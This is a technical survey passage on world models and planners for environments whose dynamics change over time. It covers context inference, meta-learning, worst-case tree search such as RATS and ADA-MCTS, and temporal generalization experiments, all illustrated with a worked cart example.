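For most robots, nobody can list the possible conditions in advance, so a context-conditioned world model learns from data what to infer. In use, it works as follows.

1. An encoder network reads the most recent transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state, and condenses them into a short vector $z$.
2. A dynamics network takes the current state, a candidate action and $z$, and predicts the next state.
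3. The planner simulates its candidate plans with the current $z$. When new transitions arrive, the encoder computes $z$ again.

Killian, Konidaris and Doshi-Velez (2017) helped establish the second step in *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*. They fed the hidden parameters into a neural network along with the state and action, so that the network could learn how the three interact.

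To train such a model, engineers collect data under many conditions, such as different payloads. The encoder reads one stretch of a recording, and the dynamics network predicts what happens next in the same recording. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the prediction error, so the encoder learns to extract whatever helps prediction, such as signs of extra weight, without needing payload labels. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) uses a related method, amortized inference, in which a network learns in advance to estimate the hidden variables, so the agent doesn't have to solve a new inference problem each time.

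Meta-learning takes a different route and prepares the model's own weights for fast updating. Let $\theta$ now stand for those weights, $L$ for the prediction error and $\alpha$ for the size of an update. One gradient step on the latest data gives

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla L(\theta;\ \text{latest data}),$$

and training looks for the starting weights $\theta$ that make $L(\theta';\ \text{next data})$ small. The model thus starts from weights that may suit no condition especially well, but from which one step leads to a good model. In the experiments in *ε-WM*, two methods of this kind, GrBAL and MOLe, learn to take one step on 16 transitions and then predict the next 16.

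For the cart with two equally common loads, the best starting value is 0.70, and the best step moves the estimate 80% of the way to a single measurement. A measurement of 0.62 gives an estimate of 0.636, which is slightly worse than picking the heavy load from the list. A measurement of 0.45 gives 0.50, which is closer to the true value of 0.45 than the list's 0.60. With 0.50, the operators would send 20 units for the 10-metre trip, and the cart would travel 9 metres.

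### Adaptation without weight updates

A large language model can pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. A world model can do the same if it uses a long record of observations and actions, called the context, in every prediction. Only its internal memory changes as it reads the context.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, distinguish two ways in which this can work. In environment recognition, the model has learned a predictor for each training environment and uses the context $C$ to decide which one applies:

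$$\hat p(o' \mid q, C) = \sum_{e} \hat p(e \mid q, C)\;\hat p_e(o' \mid q).$$

Here $q$ is the current situation and action, $o'$ is the next observation and $e$ runs over the training environments. The two-load calculation is a small example. In environment learning, the model predicts from similar situations in the context, without matching them to a known environment. For the cart, it could average the recent measurements, which would give 0.45.

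Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on each method's error in an environment not used in training. Both bounds contain a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the context length. The bound for recognition also contains a "best-matching error", the difference between the new environment and the most similar training environment. A longer context doesn't reduce this error. For the worn cart, it corresponds to the gap of 0.15 between 0.45 and 0.60.

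The bound for learning has no such term, but it grows with the number of possible states, actions and observations. It also applies only to very long contexts that cover all situations evenly. With ten states and four actions, a guarantee that holds with 95% probability needs more than about 51,600 steps.

Their first experiment used carts balancing poles, with random gravity, masses and pole lengths. They trained the same kind of model on 1, 4, 16 or 8,000 versions of the task, with roughly equal amounts of data. Models trained on one or four versions didn't adapt to unfamiliar ones. Training on 16 varied versions worked about as well as training on 8,000 similar ones, and training on 8,000 varied versions worked much better than either. The model with the most varied training needed more than ten steps of context before it overtook the one trained on four versions.

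In a second experiment, the model predicted the next camera image in a maze. Each of the four training sets contained 320 million images, but they differed in the number of mazes and the length of each recording. The table shows the quality of the predicted images in unfamiliar mazes, measured in decibels. An increase of 3 decibels means about half the squared error.

| Training data | 1 step of context | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
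|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 mazes, 10,000-step recordings | 16.37 | 21.24 | 23.17 | 24.66 | 24.65 |
| 32,000 mazes, 100-step recordings | 18.45 | 19.24 | 19.63 | 20.29 | 20.31 |
| 128 mazes, 10,000-step recordings | 17.54 | 19.43 | 20.96 | 21.54 | 21.52 |
| 128 mazes, 100-step recordings | 18.01 | 18.63 | 19.00 | 19.67 | 19.63 |

The model trained on many mazes and long recordings was the worst with one step of context and the best from ten steps on. Its advantage required both long recordings and many mazes. It did not improve between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. In mazes from the training set, the model with 128 mazes and long recordings did slightly better, at 26.00 compared with 25.05 after 10,000 steps, as expected from recognition.

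Each maze stayed the same throughout its context, so these results apply to unfamiliar environments, not changing ones. If the environment drifts, a long context has the same disadvantage as a long window, unless the model learns to give old measurements less weight. Wang and colleagues tested only the model's predictions, so their results don't show how much better an agent would act.

### Fast and slow corrections

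ε-WM addresses changes that happen during operation. When a robot arm suddenly moves less than predicted, it may have bumped into something or picked up a heavy object. The two can look alike at first, but the effect of the bump soon disappears.

The model reads the last 64 transitions and then predicts the next 40 steps (2 seconds) without new observations. It combines the predictions of three networks, called experts, whose parameters stay fixed. After each prediction error in the context, the model gives more weight to the experts that fit the new data and updates a fast and a slow correction for each expert. The fast correction uses a memory that loses 20% of its value at every step, so about half is gone after three steps. The slow correction's memory doesn't decay, so it accumulates the repeated errors caused by a heavy object, while the brief error from a bump adds little to it.

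*ε-WM* reports tests against ten other models on five simulated robot datasets. ε-WM's prediction error, averaged over several horizons, was 16% to 34% lower than that of the strongest competitor on each dataset. The strongest competitor was always either MOLe or ReBAL, a method that summarises recent history. Across 1,586 lasting changes, ε-WM's error fell by 59% within four steps of the change, compared with 49% for the strongest competitors.

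The slow memory mattered most for distant predictions. Some 20 to 30 steps after a change, ε-WM's adjustments still removed 33% of the error at the 40th predicted step, compared with 14% for the strongest competitors. When the experimenters let the slow memory and the expert weights decay as quickly as the fast memory, the adjustments removed only 4%. A test on a half-cheetah with a disabled leg joint gave direct evidence that the model infers the hidden condition. A simple classifier could tell from the fast memory which of five joints had failed, with an average accuracy of 89% across the joints, compared with 20% by chance.

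Some of ε-WM's lead over ReBAL and MOLe may come from training on complete 40-step simulations. ReBAL and MOLe trained on single steps, as in their original versions. This difference can't explain the whole lead, because a plain network trained on the same 40-step loss was less accurate than ε-WM on all five datasets.

ε-WM's lead over ReBAL shrank outside the training conditions. On one dataset, the multipliers on gravity, joint damping and torso mass went up to 3.4 in training and 5.1 in a further test. The lead was 16.4% in the ordinary test and 5.9% in the further test, where the confidence interval included zero. This compares two models, so it doesn't show how much ε-WM's own error grew.

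The evidence on control is weaker than the evidence on prediction. In a running task in which the failed joint changed twice, all the models used the same planner. ε-WM had the highest average return, 93.1, and MOLe came second with 79.3. But for six of the ten other models, the confidence interval for the difference from ε-WM included zero.

ε-WM keeps the slow memory constant during its 40 simulated steps, so it predicts that the current condition will last. Because it resets its memories before reading each new context, it also doesn't learn which condition tends to follow which.

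### Predicting the next condition

Suppose the cart carries the light load and the heavy load on alternate days. Operators who infer the load from yesterday's trips will start every morning with the wrong value. They need to infer yesterday's load and also predict that today's will be different.

Xie and colleagues built an agent, Lifelong Latent Actor-Critic (LILAC), that infers the conditions of past episodes and predicts those of the next. It assumes that a hidden variable $z$ stays constant during an episode and changes between episodes according to a fixed rule. After each episode, an inference network estimates $z$ from the whole episode. A second network is trained to reconstruct the episode's transitions and rewards from $z$, so $z$ must describe the conditions that produced them. A recurrent network predicts the next $z$ from the sequence of past estimates. The policy takes this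 prediction as an input, so the agent can act for the expected conditions from the first step of an episode.

LILAC extrapolates, as the second view recommends, but it extrapolates an inferred variable instead of using the date. The network that reconstructs transitions is a world model, but the agent uses it only in training and doesn't plan with it.

The tests covered four simulated tasks, including a robot arm with a moving target, a half-cheetah in changing wind and a legged robot with a varying payload. LILAC's returns were higher and steadier than those of three other algorithms in all four tasks, with three runs per method. Two of them, SAC and PPO, learned an average behaviour for all conditions. The third, SLAC, often failed to infer the conditions from the first steps of each episode.

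In the arm task, the target moved along a circle between episodes. LILAC did about equally well whether the target moved by 0.2 or 0.8 radians each time. It did better with a fixed target, and Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to imprecise predictions of $z$. They also note that the policy keeps the predicted $z$ for the whole episode, even if the first few steps contradict it.

Because the target moved in a circle, this test was easier than one in which a motor wears out. In the standard version, the target moved by 0.5 radians each episode and returned to nearly the same place every 12 or 13 episodes, so the agent practised on the full range of conditions. A motor that kept weakening would take both the prediction of $z$ and the policy outside the training data, which these experiments don't test.

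### What a fixed rule doesn't guarantee

The enlarged-state argument is formally valid, but it doesn't show that the unchanging rule can be learned. Adding the date to the state makes any history stationary. The rule "on day $n$, the cart's response is $g_n$" never changes, even if somebody picks each $g_n$ by rolling dice. Nobody can learn that rule from experience, because each date occurs only once. In practice, the data must contain enough examples of a rule for it to be learned.

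A single history may contain many examples of one part of the rule and hardly any of another. The cart makes many trips with each load, so the operators can learn precisely how each load affects its movements. But if the load has changed only once in twenty days, they have only one example of how loads change. If the chance of a change is the same each night, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 26%. The load on day 40 will almost certainly be the same as on day 20 if the chance is at the lower end, but is about equally likely to be either load if the chance is at the upper end.

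More histories would help, such as records from a whole fleet of carts. Simulators can also generate them easily, which is one reason these methods do well in simulated tests. The methods work best for conditions that vary often during training and stay within the range that training covered.

Even a perfectly known rule may be little help in predicting the distant future, as with the ferry. If the load switches each night with probability 0.1, one measurement on day 20 can identify that day's load with near certainty, but a forecast for day 40 is hardly better than a coin toss. Operators who must fix their plans for day 40 on the evening of day 20 therefore need commands that give acceptable results with either load.

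## Fourth view: plan for a range of possible futures

A traveller who knows that the drive to the airport takes between 30 and 60 minutes can allow 60 without forecasting the traffic, because missing the flight would be far worse than waiting at the gate. The cart's operators can plan the same way. They work out the range of values $g$ could have on the day of the trip and choose a command whose result is acceptable for all of them.

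The operators need a pattern that continues to extrapolate the wear, but they can set a range with only a limit on how fast $g$ can change. The wear may speed up, stop or reverse within that limit. Such limits often have a physical basis. For example, a motor doesn't normally lose half its strength overnight.

### The cart's worst case

On the evening of day 20, the operators know that $g$ is 0.80 and believe that it changes by at most 0.01 a day in either direction, so they expect it to be between 0.60 and 1.00 on day 40. They have to choose the command for a 10-metre trip on day 40 in advance. The penalty is 1 for each metre short of the target and 5 for each metre past it, because there are shelves behind the target. The table gives the penalties for two commands.

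| Command (units) | $g$ = 0.60 | $g$ = 0.80 | $g$ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.50 | 2.50 | 0 | 12.50 |
| 10.71 | 3.57 | 1.43 | 3.57 |

A command of 12.50 is perfect if nothing changes, but it sends a stronger cart 2.5 metres into the shelves. The command with the lowest worst-case cost makes the two extremes equally bad:

$$10 - 0.60\,u = 5\,(1.00\,u - 10), \qquad u = \frac{60}{5.6} \approx 10.71 .$$

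The operators give up 1.43 in the unchanged case to reduce the worst case from 12.50 to 3.57.

But the real cart wears down to 0.60, where the cautious command costs 3.57 and the ordinary one only 2.50. Planning for the worst case limits the highest possible cost, but it doesn't ensure a low cost in the case that occurs. Here the cautious command cost more because the operators were guarding against a stronger motor, which was never likely. If they rule that out, the range is 0.60 to 0.80, the best command is 13.04 units, and the worst-case cost falls to 2.17.

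### A limit on the rate of change

*Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) turns this idea into a general planning method. The method is meant for tasks such as flying a glider through changing air, where a pilot can measure present conditions but can hardly predict later ones.

In their non-stationary Markov decision process, the transition probabilities $p_t$ and the reward $r_t$ depend on the time step $t$. Both may change only at a limited rate. For every state $s$, action $a$ and next state $s'$,

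$$W_1\big(p_t(\cdot\mid s,a),\,p_{t'}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big) \le L_p\,|t-t'|, \qquad |r_t(s,a,s')-r_{t'}(s,a,s')| \le L_r\,|t-t'| .$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, $W_1$ is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it moves. A command of 10 units moves the cart 8.0 metres today and 7.9 metres tomorrow, so the distance between the two predictions is 0.1 metres. The total variation distance would be 1, its maximum, because the two predicted positions differ, so it would be the same for this small drift as for a complete breakdown.

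At every step, the planner receives an exact model of the present dynamics, which Lecarpentier and Rachelson call a snapshot, but no information about how the dynamics will change.

### Risk-Averse Tree Search

Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Tree Search (RATS), works like a chess program, with the environment as the opponent.

1. The planner builds a tree of possible futures from the snapshot. Each state has a branch for every action, and each action has a branch for every state that could follow. The tree ends at a fixed depth.
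2. Each state at the end of the tree gets a value. If the task is over there, the value is known, and otherwise the planner estimates it.
3. The planner then works backwards. For an action $k$ steps from now, an imaginary adversary chooses the dynamics, within a distance $L_p k$ of the snapshot, and lowers the expected reward by $(L_p + L_r)\,k$. The adversary tries to make the action's value as low as possible.
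4. Each state gets the value of its best action under these pessimistic assumptions.
5. The agent takes the best first action, observes the new state, receives a new snapshot and starts again.

The adversary lowers an action's value by moving probability towards the worst state that could follow. Lecarpentier and Rachelson's formula for this takes probability from all the other states in proportion to their probabilities. With three or more possible states, the formula may not give the worst case. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 10, a third state is worth 0, and all three are one unit apart. With a limit of 0.1, the formula lowers the expected value from 5.5 to 4.95. Taking the whole 0.1 from the state worth 10 would lower it to 4.5.

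A second simplification works in the opposite direction. The algorithm compares each future step only with the snapshot, so the adversary can break the limit on change between one step and the next. For the cart, $g$ could be 0.61 on day 39 and 1.00 on day 40. This makes the search much easier, because the adversary's choice at each point in the tree is a separate problem, but the planner also guards against changes that can't happen. A reviewer of the paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019) asked for a comparison with the exact solution on small problems.

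*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that an adversary who can keep changing the dynamics does no more harm to a given policy than one who must choose them once. The proof assumes that the range stays the same over time and that the adversary can choose separately for every state and action. In RATS the range grows with each step, so the result doesn't apply directly.

### An experiment with two bridges

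Lecarpentier and Rachelson tested RATS on a small grid. An agent starts between two goals, each worth 1, and has to cross a narrow bridge to reach either. Falling off gives a reward of -1 and ends the episode. Each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%, so the goal on the right is worth more because it is closer. At first every move works as intended, but the bridges become slippery over time.

They compared RATS with a planner that finds the best action for the latest snapshot at every step, and with one that knows all the future dynamics. The table gives the average return, with the average over the worst 5% of episodes in brackets.

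| Bridge that becomes slippery | RATS | Snapshot planner | Planner that knows the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left only | −0.03 (−0.81) | 0.48 (−0.90) | 0.47 (−0.90) |
| Both equally | −0.03 (−0.81) | −0.46 (−0.90) | −0.08 (−0.81) |
| Right only | 0.67 (0.10) | −0.78 (−0.90) | 0.66 (−0.03) |

The snapshot planner follows the first view with perfect data, since its model of the current environment is exactly right at every step. It always heads right at the start, because that goal is closer and the ice hasn't formed yet. RATS always heads left, presumably because the left bridge has fewer holes around it. Its return was about 0.5 lower than the snapshot planner's when the left bridge iced over and 1.45 higher when the right one did. The snapshot planner couldn't recover from a fall by updating its model, because falls are irreversible.

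The experiment used $L_p = 1$, a limit so loose that the planner was close to assuming that anything could happen. The cells that one move can reach are at most two grid cells apart, so for moves two or more steps ahead, the adversary can send the agent to the worst of them with certainty. In the experiment, the probability of slipping to either side never exceeded 0.45. One of the NeurIPS reviewers pointed out that the limit has to be quite small for the range to exclude much.

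RATS is also slow. With four actions and three possible next states for each, a tree six steps deep has about 3 million end points.

### Caution only where the model is unreliable

RATS needs an exact snapshot, which operators rarely have just after a change. *Act as You Learn* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does not require one. Its agent is notified of a change, for instance by an anomaly detector, but has to learn the new dynamics itself. The paper assumes that the dynamics change suddenly and then stay fixed.

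Their algorithm, ADA-MCTS, builds on Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which simulates many paths and spends most of its time on the promising ones. A neural network predicts the outcome of each action several times with different plausible weights. If the predictions disagree, the network has had too little training data on that situation. The network also estimates how random the outcome itself is. The algorithm compares both uncertainties with those of the model from before the change. If neither has risen by more than a set threshold, the simulation continues with an outcome drawn from the new model. Otherwise, it continues with the worst outcome that the old model allows. The agent is therefore cautious at first and takes more risks in the parts of the environment it has learned about.

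Luo and colleagues tested it on a frozen lake with holes, a path along a cliff, and a version of the bridge. Before the change, a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.7. The table gives average discounted rewards after that probability changed to 0.4, the slipperiest new setting, and after it changed to 1.0, where the ground was no longer slippery.

| Setting | MCTS, new dynamics given | RATS, new dynamics given | RATS, old dynamics | ADA-MCTS |
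|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake, 0.4 | −0.88 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Lake, 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Cliff, 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| Cliff, 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Bridge, 0.4 | −0.70 | −0.66 | −0.68 | −0.64 |
| Bridge, 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

ADA-MCTS beat RATS in 16 of the 18 settings, even though RATS had the true new dynamics. However, some of these differences were well within the margin of error. RATS was limited to searching three steps ahead because deeper searches took hours per decision. Even at that depth, it took 20 to 25 seconds per decision, compared with 4 to 7 for ADA-MCTS.

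Caution greatly reduced reward when the ground stopped being slippery. RATS with the old dynamics then earned no reward in any of the three environments. ADA-MCTS recovered most of the reward on the lake and the cliff but only a quarter of it on the bridge.

Ordinary MCTS scored surprisingly low on the slippery lake, at −0.88. It had the correct dynamics, which no longer changed, so a thorough search for the highest average reward should have done at least as well as a cautious one. The low score suggests that the search itself was poor. Some of the benefit of caution in these tests may therefore come from making up for a weak search rather than from handling change.

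### A common benchmark

Researchers had mostly tested such methods on their own environments. In *NS-Gym*, Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a shared set of environments. Several of them had also worked on ADA-MCTS. An experimenter can tell the agent nothing about a change, only that something has changed, or also how large the change is. In the last case, a planner also gets an up-to-date model, but never the environment's future parameter values.

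Their review classifies earlier methods by the same distinction. RATS receives notice and the new dynamics, while ADA-MCTS receives only notice. In Besbes and colleagues' slot-machine problem, the gambler receives neither.

They compared six algorithms. In the runs below, the ground became more slippery step by step. "With notice" means the planners also had the current model. AlphaZero combines tree search with a neural network trained in advance.

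| Environment | Notice | MCTS | AlphaZero | ADA-MCTS | RATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | With | 0.15 | 0.25 | – | 0.71 |
| Lake | Without | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Bridge | With | 0.18 | 0.60 | – | 0.36 |
| Bridge | Without | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Cliff | With | −847 | 78 | – | −933 |
| Cliff | Without | −908 | 76 | −1,145 | −708 |

The rewards explain much of this pattern. On the lake, the agent gets 1 for reaching the goal and nothing if it falls into a hole. Extra steps don't lower its score, so caution does little harm, and RATS reached the goal in 71% of episodes. On the cliff, the agent loses 1 point for every step and 100 for every fall, but it can carry on after a fall. AlphaZero's score of 78 means it typically reached the goal, worth 100, in about 22 steps. RATS was slow and also fell repeatedly. An episode lasts at most 200 steps, so its score of −933 must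 include about seven falls.

Keplinger and colleagues conclude that notice of a change generally helps. But in these runs, it made no difference to RATS on the lake or the bridge, and RATS did worse with notice on the cliff.

### Ranges that grow too wide

The further ahead the operators plan, the wider the range becomes. If they fix a 10-metre trip on day 20 with the same costs as before, the best guarantees are as follows.

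| Days ahead | Range of $g$ | Best command (units) | Cost if nothing changes | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79–0.81 | 12.40 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.75–0.85 | 12.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.60–1.00 | 10.71 | 1.43 | 3.57 |
| 40 | 0.40–1.20 | 9.38 | 2.50 | 6.25 |
| 80 | 0.00–1.60 | 7.50 | 4.00 | 10.00 |

Leaving the cart where it is costs 10. At a lead of 80 days, no command guarantees a lower cost, so the method gives the operators no reason to move the cart.

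General bounds weaken in the same way. In *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024), the adversary may also move only a limited amount per step. The guaranteed return of a policy can then change by up to

$$\frac{L_r}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma L_P}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

with each step of elapsed time, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $L_P$ and $L_r$ limit the changes in the dynamics and rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $L_P = 0.01$ and constant rewards, this is 0.9 per step. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the return can't exceed 10, so the bound says nothing after 12 steps.

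Operators also need a way to set the daily limit. Noise alone makes two successive measurements of $g$ differ by about 0.07, and with that as the limit, the range would reach zero within 12 days. Fitting a line to all twenty measurements instead would put the daily loss between about 0.006 and 0.014. With 0.014 as the limit in both directions, the worst-case cost for day 40 is 4.73. This assumes that future wear will be no faster than past wear, which is also an extrapolation, but a weaker one than a forecast of $g$.

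Many planners derive the range of possible futures from the learned model's uncertainty. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) maximises the worst-case return over a set of models around the estimated one. This worst-case return is a lower bound on the true return as long as the set contains the true dynamics. RAMBO-RL, described in *World Models*, trains the dynamics model as an adversary within a set of plausible dynamics. If the set reflects only how well a model fits old data, it might not include the cart's dynamics on day 40.

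An ensemble of models doesn't guarantee safer plans. In *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), an ensemble of three models predicted a robot's surroundings better than a single learned model did, with a squared error of 0.90 compared with 1.47. Yet the robot collided in 38% of episodes when it planned with the ensemble, and in 14% when it planned with the single model.

An abrupt change can exceed the limit, and the guarantee then no longer holds. If a gear fails overnight and $g$ drops from 0.80 to 0.60, the next day's command of 12.40 units produces an error of 2.56, twelve times the guaranteed maximum. The operators could raise the limit to 0.20 a day to cover such failures, but the lower end of the range would then reach zero after four days. *When Environments Shift* (2026) does not need a limit on the speed of change, because it generates synthetic data for the new conditions and uses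 them to set safety margins. Its guarantees cover one shift, and it leaves repeated shifts to future work.

### Narrowing the range

Recent data and forecasts can both keep the range from growing too wide. *An adaptive extension to robust data-driven predictive control under parametric uncertainty* (Sanchez, Fele and Limon, 2025) uses two datasets to control a system whose parameters vary within known limits. Older experiments cover the extremes, and a rolling window covers the latest behaviour. The controller must keep the system stable for everything the old data allow, and it uses the recent data to improve performance under current conditions. The old records that the first view would discard are useful because they show how much the system can vary.

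*Deadbeat Robust Model Predictive Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Systems* (2025) treats two cases. In the first, the controller knows only the range of a changing parameter. In the second, it measures the parameter at each step and predicts the next few values with a bounded error, so it has to guard only against that error. The cart's operators similarly narrowed the possibilities when they ruled out a stronger motor.

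### Caution and exploration

A cautious planner can also stop learning. After a flood closes a road, a driver who always assumes the worst will never go back to check whether it has reopened. In a changing environment, the range of possible outcomes for an action widens the longer it goes untested, so its worst case gets worse and the planner has even less reason to try it.

Optimistic planners, like those of Iten and colleagues, favour uncertain actions, so they eventually return to check whether things have changed. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026) applies optimism to the world model itself, adapting it during use when, for example, an object's mass or damping has changed. But on the icy bridge, acting optimistically could cause a fall.

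Sometimes the operators can explore safely. Suppose they test the cart in an empty yard on the morning of day 40 and measure $g$ as 0.62. With noise of 0.05, $g$ is very likely below 0.72, and the speed limit already rules out anything below 0.60. For this narrower range, the best command is 14.29 units, and the worst-case loss falls from 3.57 to 1.43.

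## Is real change regular enough to extrapolate?

On the evening of day 20, the cart's operators can forecast $g$ for day 40 by fitting a straight line to all twenty measurements or by averaging the last three. The line gives a much better forecast if the cart keeps wearing. But if a mechanic oils the dry bearing that was causing the wear, $g$ stays at 0.80, and the line's forecast of about 0.60 is too low.

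| After day 20 | True $g$ on day 40 | Typical error, straight line | Typical error, three-day average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear continues | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Wear stops on day 30 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Wear stops on day 20 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

Let $p$ be the probability that the wear continues until day 40, and suppose that otherwise it stops on day 20. The expected squared errors are

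$$\text{line: } 0.0034\,p + 0.0434\,(1-p), \qquad \text{average: } 0.0449\,p + 0.0009\,(1-p).$$

The line has the lower expected error only if $p$ is above about 0.51. Wrongly predicting a fall of 0.20 is about as bad as failing to predict one, so the operators should extrapolate only if they think the trend is more likely than not to last.

They can also predict a value between the two forecasts. If $p$ is one half, the midpoint has about half the expected squared error of either forecast. Its typical error is about 0.11 if the wear continues and 0.10 if it stops.

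The line's typical error for day 21 is 0.023 if the wear continues and 0.025 if it has just stopped, and the average does worse in both cases. Extrapolating becomes risky when the forecast is for a much later day.

To choose for day 40, the operators need to know how often trends like theirs last. Researchers have studied this mainly in dated collections of text and images. These studies involve no actions and no planner, so they give only indirect evidence about world models.

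### A comparison with the latest model

Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, asked whether past versions of a model can help predict a better one for the future. On six tasks, they trained a network on each period in turn and saved its parameters. They then built a new set of parameters from these saved versions and tested it on later periods without retraining.

| Task | Years covered | Tested on the next |
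|---|---|---|
| Predict the text of news articles | 2012–2016 | 12 months |
| Summarise news articles | 2012–2016 | 12 months |
| Tell gender from school yearbook photographs | 1930–2013 | 10 years |
| Sort news headlines by topic | 2012–2018 | 3 years |
| Sort scientific papers by subject from their titles | 2007–2022 | 6 years |
| Identify land use in satellite images | 2002–2017 | 6 years |

The two news-article tasks used T5 language models with 70 million and 770 million parameters. The other four tasks, from the Wild-Time benchmark, used smaller networks.

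A summarisation model trained in January 2012 and never updated had about 30% higher perplexity on later months than one updated every month, which left plenty of room for improvement. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the actual words.

Two of the methods stay within the range of past parameters. One averages the saved versions, and the other multiplies all the latest parameters by a number slightly below 1, which tends to make the model less confident. A third method extrapolates. If $\theta_t$ stands for the latest parameters and $\theta_{t-1}$ for the previous ones, it uses

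$$\tilde\theta = \theta_t + \alpha\,(\theta_t - \theta_{t-1}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. With $\alpha = 1$, the last change happens once more. The table gives the average accuracy in future periods on the Wild-Time tasks, in percent.

| Method | Yearbook | Headlines | Papers | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |
| Latest model, scaled down | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |
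| Average of past models | 87.3 | 68.8 | 41.1 | 28.6 |
| Extrapolated model | 81.8 | 66.3 | 40.7 | 12.5 |
| One model trained on all past data | 92.1 | 69.4 | 42.8 | 32.8 |

Extrapolation came last on every task, though the exact average for satellite images is doubtful because the paper gives a higher worst-case accuracy, 14.7%, for the same runs. The news tasks gave a similar result. When the small T5 model summarised articles from the following two years, its perplexity was 7.58 with the latest parameters, 9.27 with extrapolated ones and 7.56 with scaling down.

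Madaan and colleagues also tested five established methods for coping with changing data, and none consistently beat the latest model. Elastic weight consolidation, which discourages large changes to important parameters, did slightly better on the yearbook photographs, at 92.8%, but reached only 18.0% on the satellite images.

### Why the extrapolated models failed

Madaan and colleagues blame much of the failure on the fact that different parameters can give the same predictions, a problem that also arises in the second view. For example, a network might compute the cart's $g$ as the product of two weights. On day 19, training produces weights of 0.9 and 0.9, which give the correct value of 0.81. On day 20, training starts afresh and produces 1.6 and 0.5, which give 0.80, also correct. Repeating that change in the weights gives 2.3 and 0.1 for day 21, so the forecast for $g$ is 0.23 when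 the true value is 0.79.

The effect appeared in an experiment with artificial data whose true parameters followed a smooth curve. A linear model has only one best set of parameters, and extrapolating them worked very well. A neural network learned the same data, but its extrapolated parameters gave much worse predictions.

Starting each period's training from the previous period's parameters reduces the problem. If training on day 20 had started from 0.9 and 0.9, it might have ended at 0.894 and 0.895, and the next step would have given 0.790. Madaan and colleagues trained their models this way, and it clearly helped on language modelling. But the parameters also grew larger from period to period, which didn't happen when each period's training started from the same pretrained model. Extrapolation therefore seems to extend movement caused by continued training as well as movement caused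 by changes in the news.

In a further test, on news summarisation, Madaan and colleagues gave extrapolation an unfair advantage by using future data to choose $\alpha$ each month. The best value fluctuated, and was often below 1 and sometimes negative. A negative value means the best model lay in the opposite direction from the latest change. The values below 1 may mean little, since the paper's appendix describes a search only between −1 and 1. The negative values are better evidence that the latest change predicted the next one poorly.

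### What the comparison leaves open

The extrapolation formula uses only the last two saved models. On the cart, this would fail even though the wear is perfectly regular. If the operators draw a line through the measurements from days 19 and 20 and extend it to day 40, the typical error is $0.05 \times \sqrt{21^2 + 20^2}$, or 1.45, compared with 0.06 for a line through all twenty measurements. A saved network summarises far more data than one measurement of $g$, so its noise should be smaller, but extrapolating from only two networks would still amplify that noise.

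Madaan and colleagues partly addressed this by learning one typical change from the whole sequence of saved models, but this method still did worse than the latest model. They didn't test the more elaborate methods from the second view. They excluded recurrent networks and learned coordinates, like those in DRAIN and Koodos, because these need too much computation for large models and more periods than most dated collections contain. They also excluded models that take time as an input, such as De Silva and colleagues' prospective learner, because this would mean altering standard pretrained networks.

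The paper's conclusion therefore depends on an assumption about how the data change. Without a justified assumption, the future can differ from the past in any way, and no method can be best in every case. Madaan and colleagues think researchers should look for reasonable assumptions before they design more algorithms.

### Results on data built to change regularly

Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, report much better results with a method called LoTiC (Low-rank Time-varying Core). It builds on LoRA, a cheap way to adapt a large model. LoRA leaves the model's original weights alone and adds to each chosen weight matrix a product $BA$ of two thin matrices. LoTiC inserts a small square matrix between them:

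$$\Delta W_t = B\,F_t\,A, \qquad F_t = \exp(tM).$$

$B$, $A$ and $M$ are the same for all periods, so only $F_t$ changes with time, and the exponential lets it grow, shrink or rotate at constant rates. Because all periods share $B$ and $A$, similar models can't end up with unrelated descriptions, as happened with the two weights in the example. The part that changes is also small, since the matrices $M$ add only 6,144 numbers to LoRA's 4.7 million in a model with 8 billion parameters.

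Two of the tests used data that rotated by 18 degrees from one period to the next. The models trained on 15 periods and then classified the next five. On two crescent-shaped groups of points, LoTiC's error was between 0.6% and 2.4%, depending on the size of the underlying model, while models trained on the last period alone had errors of about 13%. On rotating images of handwritten digits, LoTiC's error was 8.6% with the smaller network and 7.3% with the larger, compared with 45.9% and 37.5% for models trained on the last period alone.

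These results show that a large network can learn a regular change and extrapolate it to unseen angles. But the experimenters chose a constant rotation, which a matrix exponential is well suited to describing, so the results are not evidence that real changes are regular.

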